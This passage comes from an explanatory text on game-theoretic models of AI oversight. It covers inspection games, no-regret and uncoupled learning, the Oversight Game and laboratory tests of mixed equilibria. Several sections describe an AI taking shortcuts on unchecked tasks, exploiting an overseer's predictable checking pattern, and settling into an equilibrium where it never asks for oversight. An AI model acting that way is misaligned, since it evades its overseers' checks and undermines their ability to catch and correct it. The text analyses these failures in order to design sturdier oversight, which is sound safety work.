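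Limited feedback slows learning. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games in which players see only their own payoffs. It measures exploitability, or how much the players could gain by switching to best responses. After T rounds, the exploitability of average play can shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2), but if current play has to converge, the best possible rate in general is T^(−1/4). Reducing exploitability tenfold therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds for current play, compared with 100 times as many for average play.

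The inspection game shows why. When the AI takes shortcuts on exactly 20% of tasks, checking and trusting give the overseer the same payoff, so its payoffs don't help it learn which is better. As one side gets closer to equilibrium, the other can learn less from its payoffs. The slower rate doesn't apply to players who can see each other's actions, but an overseer who trusts the AI on a task usually doesn't see what the AI did.

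### What no-regret learning guarantees

No-regret learning comes closest to reaching equilibrium in every game. A player can achieve no regret against any opponent, whatever learning rule the opponent uses. If both players achieve it, their average joint play in any game approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, where neither player would gain by committing beforehand to a single action.

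In the inspection game, this is enough to determine the Nash equilibrium. Each letter in this table stands for the share of tasks in its cell.

| | AI complies | AI takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer checks** | w | d |
| **Overseer trusts** | v | u |

If the overseer had always checked, it would have lost 1 more on each task in v and saved 4 on each task in u. It therefore has no regret about this option only if 4u ≤ v. By the same reasoning, the option of always trusting requires w ≤ 4d. For the AI, always complying requires 3d ≤ u, and always taking the shortcut requires v ≤ 3w. Together these give

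4u ≤ v ≤ 3w ≤ 12d ≤ 4u.

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms must be equal. Since the shares add up to 1, u is 15%, d is 5%, w is 20% and v is 60%, the same as at the Nash equilibrium.

Other games have coarse correlated equilibria that no sensible player would choose. Suppose an AI can report its work in format A or format B, and the overseer must prepare to read one of them. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the formats match and 0 otherwise. Each can also use a laborious version of either format, which works equally well but reduces that side's payoff by 0.3. The laborious versions are strictly dominated, meaning that another action is better whatever the other side does. Now suppose both sides use laborious A half the time and laborious B the other half, always matching. Each averages 0.7. A player who always used the easy version of one format would have matched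 only half the time and averaged 0.5. Neither side therefore has any regret, even though both choose a dominated action every time.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk generalize this example. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs no-regret learners that converge to this kind of play. But Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also prove that the share of dominated actions shrinks to zero under a large class of no-regret rules, in which players choose only actions they regret not having used more. An analyst who knows only that both sides have low regret can't tell whether they will keep playing dominated actions.

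Swap regret, a stricter standard, measures how much better a player would have done by replacing one action with another every time it came up. When players have no swap regret, their average play is a correlated equilibrium, which excludes strictly dominated actions. But Piliouras and colleagues show that play from round to round can be chaotic even when swap regret falls as fast as possible.

### Not knowing the other side's payoffs

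Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no uncoupled learning rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even when the games are limited to those with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell attribute the lack of a universal rule to this missing information about other players' payoffs. Replicator dynamics, fictitious play and ordinary gradient learning are all uncoupled.

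The proof covers deterministic rules that run in continuous time, vary smoothly and depend only on the current state. It also requires convergence to be robust, meaning that small disturbances near the equilibrium shrink exponentially. It doesn't assume that players try to increase their payoffs. One counterexample has two players, each with a continuum of strategies. The other has three players with two actions each, and each player wants to differ from the next.

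The main step of the three-player proof also works in the inspection game. Suppose the AI takes shortcuts on 20% of tasks and the overseer checks 12.5%. If the AI's penalty for an exposed shortcut is 3, the overseer should move up towards its equilibrium rate of 25%. If the penalty is 7, the overseer is already at its equilibrium rate and should stay there. The overseer's own payoffs are the same in both cases, so an uncoupled rule must treat them alike. If the rule stays at equilibrium in the second case, it must also leave the overseer at 12.5% in the first. Any checking rate near 25% is the equilibrium rate for some penalty, so the rule does not move the overseer back to 25% while the AI stays at 20%. By the same argument, it does not move the AI back to 20% while the overseer stays at 25%. A smooth rule that moves neither player back in this way cannot produce the robust convergence that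 the theorem requires.

Each method that converges in the inspection game breaks one of these assumptions. Optimistic methods use information from an earlier round. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics are not smooth at the equilibrium, because the overseer moves away from trust faster than towards it. This obstacle does not arise in strictly zero-sum games, because players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's.

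Randomness can help too. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium (one in fixed actions) in any game that has one. This result doesn't cover the inspection game, which has no pure equilibrium.

### Obstacles that remain with full information

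Even players who know all the payoffs may have no learning rule that reaches equilibrium in every game. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) consider deterministic, continuous rules that leave players where they are at every Nash equilibrium. They count a rule as converging only if some measure of distance from equilibrium falls steadily whenever players are not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that no such rule converges in a certain game with three actions per player.

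That game's equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments. A convergent rule would have to draw the whole space of strategies towards the loop without moving any point on it. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't. For much the same reason, nobody can shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

The game is degenerate, meaning that its loop depends on exact ties between payoffs, and almost any small change to them breaks the loop. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues show that a rule can converge by picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. But the impossibility returns, even without exact ties, if the target is the whole set of approximate equilibria. Calculations in an earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), suggest that it holds for errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. These results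 don't apply to rules that use chance, because jumping around at random eventually lands near an equilibrium, although it may take exponentially long.

Moving in a straight line to an equilibrium is hardly learning, since the players must already know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise. They describe two families of rules that converge in non-degenerate games and show that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, even a single step of either is in general intractable to compute. One step of the straight-line rule gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and there is a fast method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. A fast way to compute the step would therefore give a fast way to find an equilibrium, and computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do that for all games.

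They conjecture that the same is true of every convergent rule. This is hard to prove because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might still need exponentially many of them, which would be consistent with what is known about the difficulty of finding equilibria. They prove a partial version for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress. The difficulty of finding equilibria matters only in large games, since the inspection game can be solved in two lines of algebra.

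Neural networks raise a further problem. A network in training adjusts many continuous parameters by small steps, so the natural target is a local equilibrium, where, to a first approximation, neither side can improve its payoff by a small change. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which each side sets three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is a quadratic function of all six. The game's local equilibria are a six-edged loop and one separate point.

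No continuous, deterministic learning rule can keep each of these local equilibria fixed and also make the full set a stable attractor for all starting points. This result covers gradient steps, momentum and optimistic methods. It still holds under small changes to the payoffs if the target is a sufficiently tight set of approximate local equilibria. It does not cover randomised rules or rules designed to reach one selected equilibrium. The usual guarantee for zero-sum games doesn't apply here, because it requires each player's payoff to be linear in that player's own probabilities.

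These theorems show that no rule of a certain kind succeeds in every game of a certain class, or that the players cannot make a whole set of equilibria stable at once. They do not show that learning fails to converge in a particular oversight game, and a rule made for one game can still reach that game's equilibrium. For example, an overseer who learns by gradient steps and is also steadily pulled towards checking 25% of tasks can reach the inspection game's equilibrium when the AI's penalty is 3. If the penalty were 7, the same overseer would settle somewhere other than the equilibrium.

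### How typical are the failures?

Worst-case theorems don't show how often learning fails in practice. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) filled payoff tables with random numbers and looked for best-response cycles like the one in the inspection game. Cycles were more common when players had more actions and more opposed interests. With ten actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, 97.3% of games had at least one cycle.

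They then ran six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player. The share of cycles in a game's best-response structure was a good predictor of how often each rule failed. Fictitious play failed less often than predicted because it often found mixed equilibria. Random games may be a poor guide to real ones, which people design, but Pangallo and colleagues argue that anyone who expects real games to behave better should explain why.

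Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* for random games that have a pure equilibrium and many players relative to the number of actions. In all but a tiny fraction of these games, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium. In each round, each player either switches to a best response or, with some probability, repeats the last action. The repetition prevents players from endlessly switching in step. Cycles are still common in these games, but there is nearly always a way out of them. The researchers do not address how long players take to find it.

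Whether best responses can reach equilibrium depends heavily on the number of players. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026), the same researchers study how often best responses can lead from every starting point to every pure equilibrium as the number of actions grows. With three players, this fails in about 1.3% of random games that have a pure equilibrium, and with four players in about 0.002%. With two players, the share of games in which it succeeds falls to zero. Equilibria in two-player games become much easier to reach if players sometimes accept any improvement instead of always choosing the best one. This could matter for debates between two AI models, which Johnston and colleagues mention as a game with very many actions, since each move is a passage of text.

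### Sorting oversight games by their incentives

*The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) describes the four patterns of best responses that are possible with two players, two actions each and no ties. Both players may have a dominant action, or only one may. If neither does, the game is either a coordination game with two pure equilibria or a game like matching pennies with none. If a coin toss decided each player's best response to each action of the other, three quarters of these games would have a dominant action for at least one player, an eighth would be coordination games, and an eighth would be like matching pennies, as the inspection game is. In oversight games, however, a conflict between saving effort and avoiding detection tends to produce the matching pennies pattern.

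| Incentives | Oversight example | What theory promises |
|---|---|---|
| One side has a dominant action | Checking is worthwhile whatever the AI does | Current play converges under most learning rules |
| Both sides share a goal | The off-switch game, or choosing a common reporting format | Current play converges if the players don't switch in step, but perhaps to a poor equilibrium |
| The sides are opposed and the overseer has two actions | The inspection game | Average play converges, but current play may circle |
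| The sides are partly opposed and each has three or more actions | Several kinds of audit against several kinds of shortcut | Nothing in general; even the averages may cycle |
| Networks train against each other by small steps | An AI system and an AI monitor | Nothing in general, even if the game is zero-sum |

An overseer can sometimes end the cycle. Suppose that reading the code also teaches the engineer something worth 2, whether or not the AI has cheated. Checking then has a payoff of +1 instead of −1, which is better than trusting in either case. The engineer therefore always checks, and the AI learns to comply. A side benefit of 0.5 would reduce the loss from checking, but the best responses would still form a cycle.

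## Which equilibrium does learning select when there are several?

When an overseer and an AI system share a goal, many learning rules bring them to an equilibrium. But such a game can have several equilibria, and in some of them neither side prevents a harm even though preventing it would leave both better off.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025; ICML 2026) study a model of this kind in *The Oversight Game*. An AI system has a fixed base policy that proposes an action in each situation, or state. At every step, the AI either plays, carrying out the proposed action, or asks for oversight. At the same moment, the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead. The human cannot override an AI that plays, which represents settings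 where intervening by force is impractical or impossible.

The human and the AI receive the same reward. Both lose a large amount, λ, if an unsafe action goes ahead, and a small amount each time the AI asks or the human oversees. The loss from overseeing is the same even if the AI plays instead of asking, just as a reviewer who keeps an afternoon free for questions loses the afternoon even if nobody asks any.

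The theory assumes a Markov potential game, which is a potential game in which play moves from state to state. Each player's long-run reward is a shared potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy. Games in which the players share a reward, such as the off-switch game, always have this structure.

Theorem 1 shows that if an AI raises its long-run reward by no longer asking in one state, the human's reward doesn't fall, provided that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the AI asks less. Overman and Bayati call this condition the ask-burden assumption, and it requires that being asked is not a benefit in itself. The theorem holds because the AI's extra term depends only on the human, so the AI's gain must come from a rise in the potential, which is also part of the human's reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem is immediate when the human and the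 AI share a reward.

The theorem's guarantee is limited because it holds the human's policy fixed. If the human always trusts the AI, an AI that stops asking before a dangerous action spares both sides a useless question. This makes the human slightly better off, as the theorem requires, but the dangerous action still goes ahead, as it would have if the AI had asked.

Theorem 2 assumes that at least one pair of policies avoids every unsafe action. In the safe pair with the lowest cost of oversight, neither side can reduce that cost by changing its policy alone while keeping play safe. Overman and Bayati also prove that if λ is large enough, and every unsafe pair causes a violation with at least some minimum probability, then every pair that earns the highest possible reward is safe. Neither result shows that learning will find one of these pairs.

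For learning, they rely on proofs that independent policy gradient, a form of gradient learning, converges to a Nash equilibrium in these games. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves this for a faster variant. Convergence rules out the endless cycling of the inspection game, but it does not ensure that the equilibrium is safe.

### An equilibrium without oversight

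It is a Nash equilibrium for the AI always to play and the human always to trust, because neither side gains by changing alone, in one state or in many. If only the AI starts asking, the human still trusts, so the same actions go ahead and the only difference is the cost of asking. If only the human starts overseeing, the AI still plays, and the only difference is the cost of overseeing. The equilibrium exists however dangerous the base policy is, and a heavier penalty doesn't remove it, because neither side can avoid the penalty alone.

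Trembling-hand perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium either, because each side does strictly worse by changing its strategy alone, and very rare mistakes by the other side can't reverse that. But if the other side departs from the equilibrium often enough, a side does better by changing, and it is easy to calculate how often that is.

Take a single state in which the proposed action causes harm with probability p, and assume that a correction always prevents the harm. Asking costs c for certain. It saves λp on average if the human oversees, and nothing otherwise. If the human oversees with probability o, asking therefore pays only if o × λp is greater than c, or

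o > c/(λp).

By the same argument, overseeing pays only if the AI asks often enough. In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati set λ at 50 and the costs of asking and overseeing at 0.1 each, which gives these thresholds:

| Chance of harm | Asking pays if the human oversees more than | Better equilibrium for both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% of the time | Ask and oversee |
| 10% | 2% | Ask and oversee |
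| 1% | 20% | Ask and oversee |
| 0.3% | 67% | Play and trust |
| 0.1% | (never pays) | Play and trust (the only one) |

Almost any oversight makes it worthwhile for the AI to ask when harm is certain, but the human must be fairly attentive if harm is unlikely yet still worth preventing. The row for 0.3% shows the opposite failure, where the two sides can settle into asking and overseeing even though both would be better off if they did neither.

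At a 1% chance of harm, the shared payoffs are as follows.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| **AI asks** | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Which equilibrium learning reaches depends on the starting rates. Let a be the rate of asking and o the rate of overseeing, and suppose each side changes its rate in proportion to the effect on the reward. Then a changes at the rate 0.5o − 0.1 and o changes at the rate 0.5a − 0.1. Their sum changes at the rate 0.5(a + o) − 0.2, so it grows if it starts above 40% and shrinks if it starts below. A pair that starts with 5% asking and 10% overseeing ends with no oversight. An AI that starts out never asking can end up asking only if the human starts by overseeing more than 40% of the time.

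If the two starting rates were drawn at random, their sum would be below 40% in only 8% of cases. But deployed systems don't start at random, and a company that buys an AI system to save its staff time may well begin with low rates of both asking and overseeing.

### Experiments that began with frequent oversight

Overman and Bayati's first experiment uses a small grid world called Lavaland. They trained a base policy to cross a grid of only paths and grass, then froze the policy and placed lava across the paths at three points. Without oversight, the policy walks through the lava at all three points. The simulated human can recognise lava but doesn't know where the goal is, and corrects the AI by choosing a safe move at random. Over 5,000 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing both fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%.

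When the next step leads into lava, harm is certain and the threshold is 0.2%. Training began at about 250 times that rate, so the pair started well inside the region where learning leads to oversight.

In a variant with different rewards, only the AI was penalized for asking (0.05) and only the human for overseeing (0.5). Violations still fell to zero, with the AI asking on about 40% of steps and the human overseeing on about 32%. The theoretical guarantee for this case is much weaker than the result. It allows an AI that gains by asking less to lower the human's long-run reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the maximum size of each player's private rewards and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, this limit is 200, equal to the penalty for four violations.

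The second experiment uses 144 scenarios adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an AI assistant works with simulated email, payment and other tools. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to let party guests in through a smart lock but doesn't say when their access should end. Two separately fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3. Overman and Bayati trained the pair on 114 scenarios and tested it on the other 30. In the ten successful runs they report, the models asked and oversaw at more than 99% of risky steps on average. At safe steps, the average rates were 3.9% for asking and 2.7% for overseeing, although in one run the AI asked at 19.3% of safe steps.

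This experiment had no human participants, and Overman and Bayati call tests with real overseers important future work. The models also had a favourable start, since they were prompted to ask or oversee when an action could be risky or the task was unclear. Both did so at about 85% of risky steps before training had any effect. At one decision in the smart-lock scenario, the chance of harm is 80% and the penalty is 40. If a correction only prevents that penalty, asking is the better choice once the human oversees more than 3/(0.8 × 40), or about 9%, of the time.

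The experiment is good evidence that training can refine existing oversight, keeping it at risky steps and removing most of it elsewhere. It doesn't test whether training can create oversight when the AI seldom asks and the human seldom oversees. In a lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati warn that a human will stop giving useful responses if the AI asks too often. If a tired human oversaw less often than the threshold rate, the AI would do better to stop asking, and the pair could end up in the equilibrium without oversight.

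### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the Oversight Game, both sides know how risky each state is. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, by Yunjin Tong, only the AI knows how good its proposed action is, and only the human knows how much each outcome matters.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall. The operator cannot see this and believes there is a 30% chance that the grab is hazardous. A safe grab is worth 430 to the operator on average, and a hazardous one −840. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator would trust the robot even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and goes ahead despite the hazard its sensors detected.

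If both sides understood a request as a sign of danger, the operator would stop the robot. The robot doesn't know whether its operator minds accidents this much, but asking would be worthwhile if the chance of that were above 100/840 (about 12%). The operator's initial belief about the hazard wouldn't matter, because the request would reveal the hazard. If the operator ignores what a request implies, their initial belief in the hazard must exceed 430/1270 (about 34%) before oversight begins. Tong attributes the avoidable harm between the two rules to requests that aren't credible.

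Repetition can solve the problem in two ways. The operator may learn from accidents, quickly if they are obvious and slowly if they are subtle. If the operator starts with a 5% belief in the hazard and a typical round of work raises the odds by about 5%, Tong's formula gives an average of at least 46 rounds before the belief passes 34%. Or the robot can ask only when there is a hazard, and keep asking even though the operator at first trusts it. The first request lowers the payoff by 100 and prevents nothing, but the operator learns from it that the hazard is real, so later requests work. Tong shows that this strategy is better than never asking, provided the robot thinks it likely enough that the operator minds accidents, but doesn't compare it with waiting for the operator to learn from accidents.

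In Tong's model, overseeing also lowers the human's payoff only when the AI has asked. If the same rule applies to the single state with a known chance of harm, a human facing an AI that always plays loses nothing by being ready to oversee. If the AI then asks even once by mistake, being ready raises the human's payoff, as long as the expected harm exceeds the loss from overseeing. Trembling-hand perfection therefore rules out the equilibrium without oversight, which it cannot do when being ready itself lowers the payoff. An organisation might get closer to this case by having reviewers do other work until a request arrives.

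### Risk dominance and rare mistakes

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two standard ways to compare equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for everyone. Risk dominance concerns how safe each equilibrium's actions are for a player who is unsure what the other will do. When two players have two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses that each player would suffer if they deviated alone.

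The two criteria can disagree in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting rabbits. The stag is worth 2 to each hunter if both hunt it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Rabbits are worth 1.5 whatever the other hunter does. Both hunters do better if they hunt the stag together. But a hunter loses only 0.5 by switching to rabbits when the other hunts the stag, and 1.5 by switching to the stag when the other hunts rabbits, so hunting rabbits is risk-dominant. A hunter should choose the stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to do the same.

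In the one-state Oversight Game, payoff dominance and risk dominance always select the same equilibrium. If one side alone leaves either equilibrium, the result is one of the same two outcomes, in which one side makes an effort and the other doesn't. Since payoffs are shared, each side loses more by leaving the better equilibrium. At a 1% chance of harm, leaving the oversight equilibrium lowers the payoff by 0.4, while leaving the no-oversight equilibrium lowers it by 0.1. Garrido-Merchán proves that equilibria in shared-payoff games can fall short of the best outcome by any amount, and reports that learners who explore independently tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. With only two actions each, this tendency would favour oversight whenever the oversight equilibrium has the higher payoff. With more actions, learners may avoid the best one because it gives poor results when the partner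 is exploring.

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, gave a reason based on learning to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium. They studied populations whose members usually respond to what others have recently done but occasionally make mistakes. Such a population stays near one equilibrium until enough people err at once to push it to the other. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium that takes the most mistakes to leave, which is called stochastically stable. In games with two players and two actions, this is generally the risk-dominant equilibrium.

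For example, suppose ten reviewers work with several AI systems at a 1% chance of harm. An AI system does better by asking when more than 20% of reviewers oversee. If everyone starts by trusting, three reviewers must start overseeing by mistake, for long enough that the AI systems respond. If everyone starts by overseeing, nine must stop by mistake for long enough, so oversight is much harder to leave than trust.

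The theory describes the very long run, however, so a company cannot count on chance to move it from no oversight to oversight. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of overseeing by mistake in any month, three or more of the ten will do so in the same month about once in 700 years. With 100 reviewers, 21 would have to do so in the same month, which in practice will never happen.

The result also assumes that mistakes in both directions are about equally likely. This seems doubtful for people, whose attention tends to decline when they rarely find anything. Suppose each overseeing reviewer has a 50% chance of lapsing in a given month. At least nine of the ten would then lapse in the same month about 1% of the time, roughly 90 times as often as three trusting reviewers would start overseeing by mistake. No oversight would then be the harder equilibrium to leave.

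Learners can also reach a better equilibrium without mistakes, by taking into account how their behaviour affects what their partner learns next. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) compared learners that do this with ordinary policy gradient. In a Stag Hunt, these learners reached the cooperative equilibrium from 42.6% of starting points, compared with 27.0% for ordinary policy gradient. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their success rate was 37%, compared with 8%. The benefit was much less clear with neural networks. Only one environment showed any difference, and there the typical run of every method scored zero and the highest average was due to a single run.

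The method also distorts the final equilibrium if it continues forever, so Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend fading it out once the learners are close to the desired outcome. An overseer could similarly check much more than necessary at first and cut back only after the AI asks reliably.

### How groups of people settle on bad equilibria

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiments on this problem, in which people in a group repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort (Crawford, 1997, *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*). Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a person who chose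 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same level was an equilibrium, whichever level it was.

In groups of 14 to 16, 31% of people began with an effort of 7 and 2% with an effort of 1. Over about ten rounds, the groups still drifted towards 1, the worst equilibrium for everyone. When the same people played in random pairs, their efforts changed slowly, with little or no trend.

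Large groups do worse because one low choice wastes everyone else's effort. Raising effort by one level increases a player's expected payoff only if there is a more than 50% chance that everyone else will choose at least that level. With 14 others choosing independently, each must be more than 95% likely to do so, compared with 50% for a single partner. Oversight becomes more fragile for the same reason when it depends on more participants. Suppose that stopping a harmful action requires the AI to ask, a reviewer to oversee and a manager to approve, and that each step lowers the payoff of whoever takes it by 0.1. At a 1% chance of harm, acting is worthwhile for each participant only if each of the other two acts more than 45% of the time, compared with 20% when only two participants are involved.

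In other versions, the group's starting point decided the outcome. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991), pay depended on the median effort of nine people instead of the lowest, and every group settled at the median of its first round, which was usually inefficient. Crawford explains both patterns with a model in which people are very unsure at first what others will do and become less unsure with experience. Early uncertainty lowers the minimum, because somebody in a large group is likely to choose a low number and the others adjust to it, but it doesn't push the median up or down. As the uncertainty fades, people stop experimenting, and the group stays where it is. In the theory of stochastic stability, mistakes never fade in this way, so the theory may be of little use for understanding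 groups whose habits have already formed.

One change to the median game reliably produced the best equilibrium. In a 1993 experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the nine places in each round among 18 people. In all eight groups, the bidding rose until the price was worth paying only if everyone chose the highest effort, and within three to five rounds everyone did. Without the auction, all six groups had settled on worse equilibria. By paying that price, people showed the others that they intended to choose the highest effort. A request can have the same effect in Tong's warehouse if asking lowers the robot's payoff, because the robot then has reason to ask only if the operator's response will matter.

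## Do people converge to equilibrium in laboratory games?

In coordination games, groups of people usually settle on an equilibrium within about ten rounds, though often not the best one. Equilibrium is harder to reach in the inspection game, because players have to randomise at the right rates. Economists have had people play many games like this against each other, and the results are mixed at best.

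### Average rates and individual sequences

Barry O'Neill published the best-known test in 1987. Twenty-five pairs of people each played a card game 105 times. Each player held a joker and three number cards, and both players showed one card at the same time. The first player won if both cards were jokers or if they were two different numbers, and otherwise the second player won. Because a round could only be won or lost, attitudes to risk could not affect the equilibrium. In equilibrium, both players show the joker 40% of the time and each number 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of rounds. In the experiment, first players showed the joker 36% of the time, second players showed it 43% of the time, and first players won 41% of rounds.

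James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed these data in 1990 and found much less support for equilibrium play. Many individuals played far from the equilibrium rates, but their deviations partly cancelled out in the averages. Their choices also depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. In equilibrium there is no such dependence, so an opponent has no pattern to exploit.

Such patterns would matter to an overseer. Suppose an engineer checks 25% of tasks, exactly the equilibrium rate, but never checks two in a row. An AI system that learned the pattern would take a shortcut on the task after every check. It would comply on all other tasks, where the chance of a check is one in three. Undetected shortcuts would rise from 15% of tasks to 25%, and the engineer's average payoff would fall from −1 to −1.5, even though the recorded checking rate would still match the equilibrium.

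In 1998, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth gathered all the experiments they could find in which people played a game with a single, mixed equilibrium for at least 100 rounds. In some of these games, even average play was far from equilibrium. A one-parameter reinforcement model, in which people repeat whatever has paid well, predicted behaviour better than the equilibrium did.

### Predictions that allow for noise

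People who don't play the Nash equilibrium may still settle on something else. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compares Nash equilibrium with four rival predictions in twelve games. Each side has two actions, and each game has only a mixed equilibrium. The experiment used 108 groups of eight people, who played 200 rounds against randomly chosen opponents from their own group.

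The most widely used of the rivals is quantal response equilibrium, where learners with an entropy bonus also come to rest. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 as a model of people who make mistakes, but fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. In the usual logit form, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all the player's actions, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows they approach best responses. At equilibrium, the payoffs in the formula are the ones that the other side's noisy behaviour actually produces.

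For the inspection game, with c the checking rate and s the shortcut rate, the formula gives

c = 1/(1 + e^(λ(1 − 5s)))

s = 1/(1 + e^(λ(4c − 1))).

The Nash rates of 25% and 20% cannot satisfy these equations, because at those rates both sides are indifferent, and an indifferent player in this model chooses each action half the time. With λ = 1, the overseer checks 54% of tasks and the AI takes shortcuts on 24%. At that checking rate, the expected payoff of a shortcut is 1 − 4 × 0.54, or about −1.2, so the AI takes shortcuts only by mistake.

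Two of the other rivals assume that players rely on small samples. In action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls seven of the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to them. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls six payoffs from each action and picks the action with the higher total. Impulse balance equilibrium assumes that players respond to regret. After a round in which the other action would have given a higher payoff, a player feels an impulse towards it proportional to the shortfall, and shortfalls below the payoff the player could have guaranteed count double. An overseer who checks and finds nothing has an impulse of 1 towards trusting, and one who trusts a shortcut has an impulse of 8 towards checking. At equilibrium, the impulses in each direction balance.

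The five concepts give the following rates for the inspection game with people in both roles. The second figure in each cell is the rate after the penalty for an exposed shortcut rises from 3 to 7.

| Concept | Checks | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% → 12.5% | 20% → 20% |
| Quantal response, λ = 2 | 44% → 26% | 18% → 10% |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 54% → 39% | 24% → 11% |
| Action sampling | 38% → 25% | 18% → 14% |
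| Payoff sampling | 41% → 26% | 22% → 17% |
| Impulse balance | 54% → 43% | 13% → 9% |

Only Nash equilibrium implies that a heavier penalty does not change the shortcut rate. Under all four alternative models, both the shortcut rate and the inspection rate fall, because a player's own payoffs directly affect that player's behaviour.

Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first and Nash last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, corrected errors in the calculations and concluded that Nash clearly fits worst and the other four fit about equally well. In a reply under the same title, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections and agreed about Nash, but still thought quantal response somewhat weaker than the two sampling concepts.

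It is harder to say which rival an analyst should use to predict behaviour. Selten and colleagues point out that the best-fitting value of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 across the sets of experiments that Brunner and colleagues examined. A λ of 0 would mean that people choose each option equally often. Because λ varies this much, quantal response equilibrium can fit past behaviour well and still poorly predict how often a particular reviewer will check.

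### Raising the penalty in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009) report the clearest test of the penalty prediction in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. They recruited 196 people in Leipzig. Half were citizens, who earned money in a quiz and could then steal it from each other. The other half were inspectors, who could spend points to find out whether a particular citizen had stolen. Everyone kept the same role for 30 rounds but met new people in each round. A thief gained 5 points per theft. An inspector lost 5 points per inspection and gained 10 if it exposed a theft.

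The penalty for an exposed theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. At the Nash equilibrium, raising the penalty from 6 to 25 should reduce inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Some groups began with the light penalty and others with the heavy one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| Penalty | When it applied | Inspections: predicted | Inspections: observed | Thefts: predicted | Thefts: observed |
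|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Rounds 1–15 | 83% | 48–56% | 50% | 54–66% |
| 6 | Rounds 16–30 | 83% | 54–64% | 50% | 64–72% |
| 25 | Rounds 1–15 | 20% | 42–56% | 50% | 44–52% |
| 25 | Rounds 16–30 | 20% | 31–40% | 50% | 33–46% |

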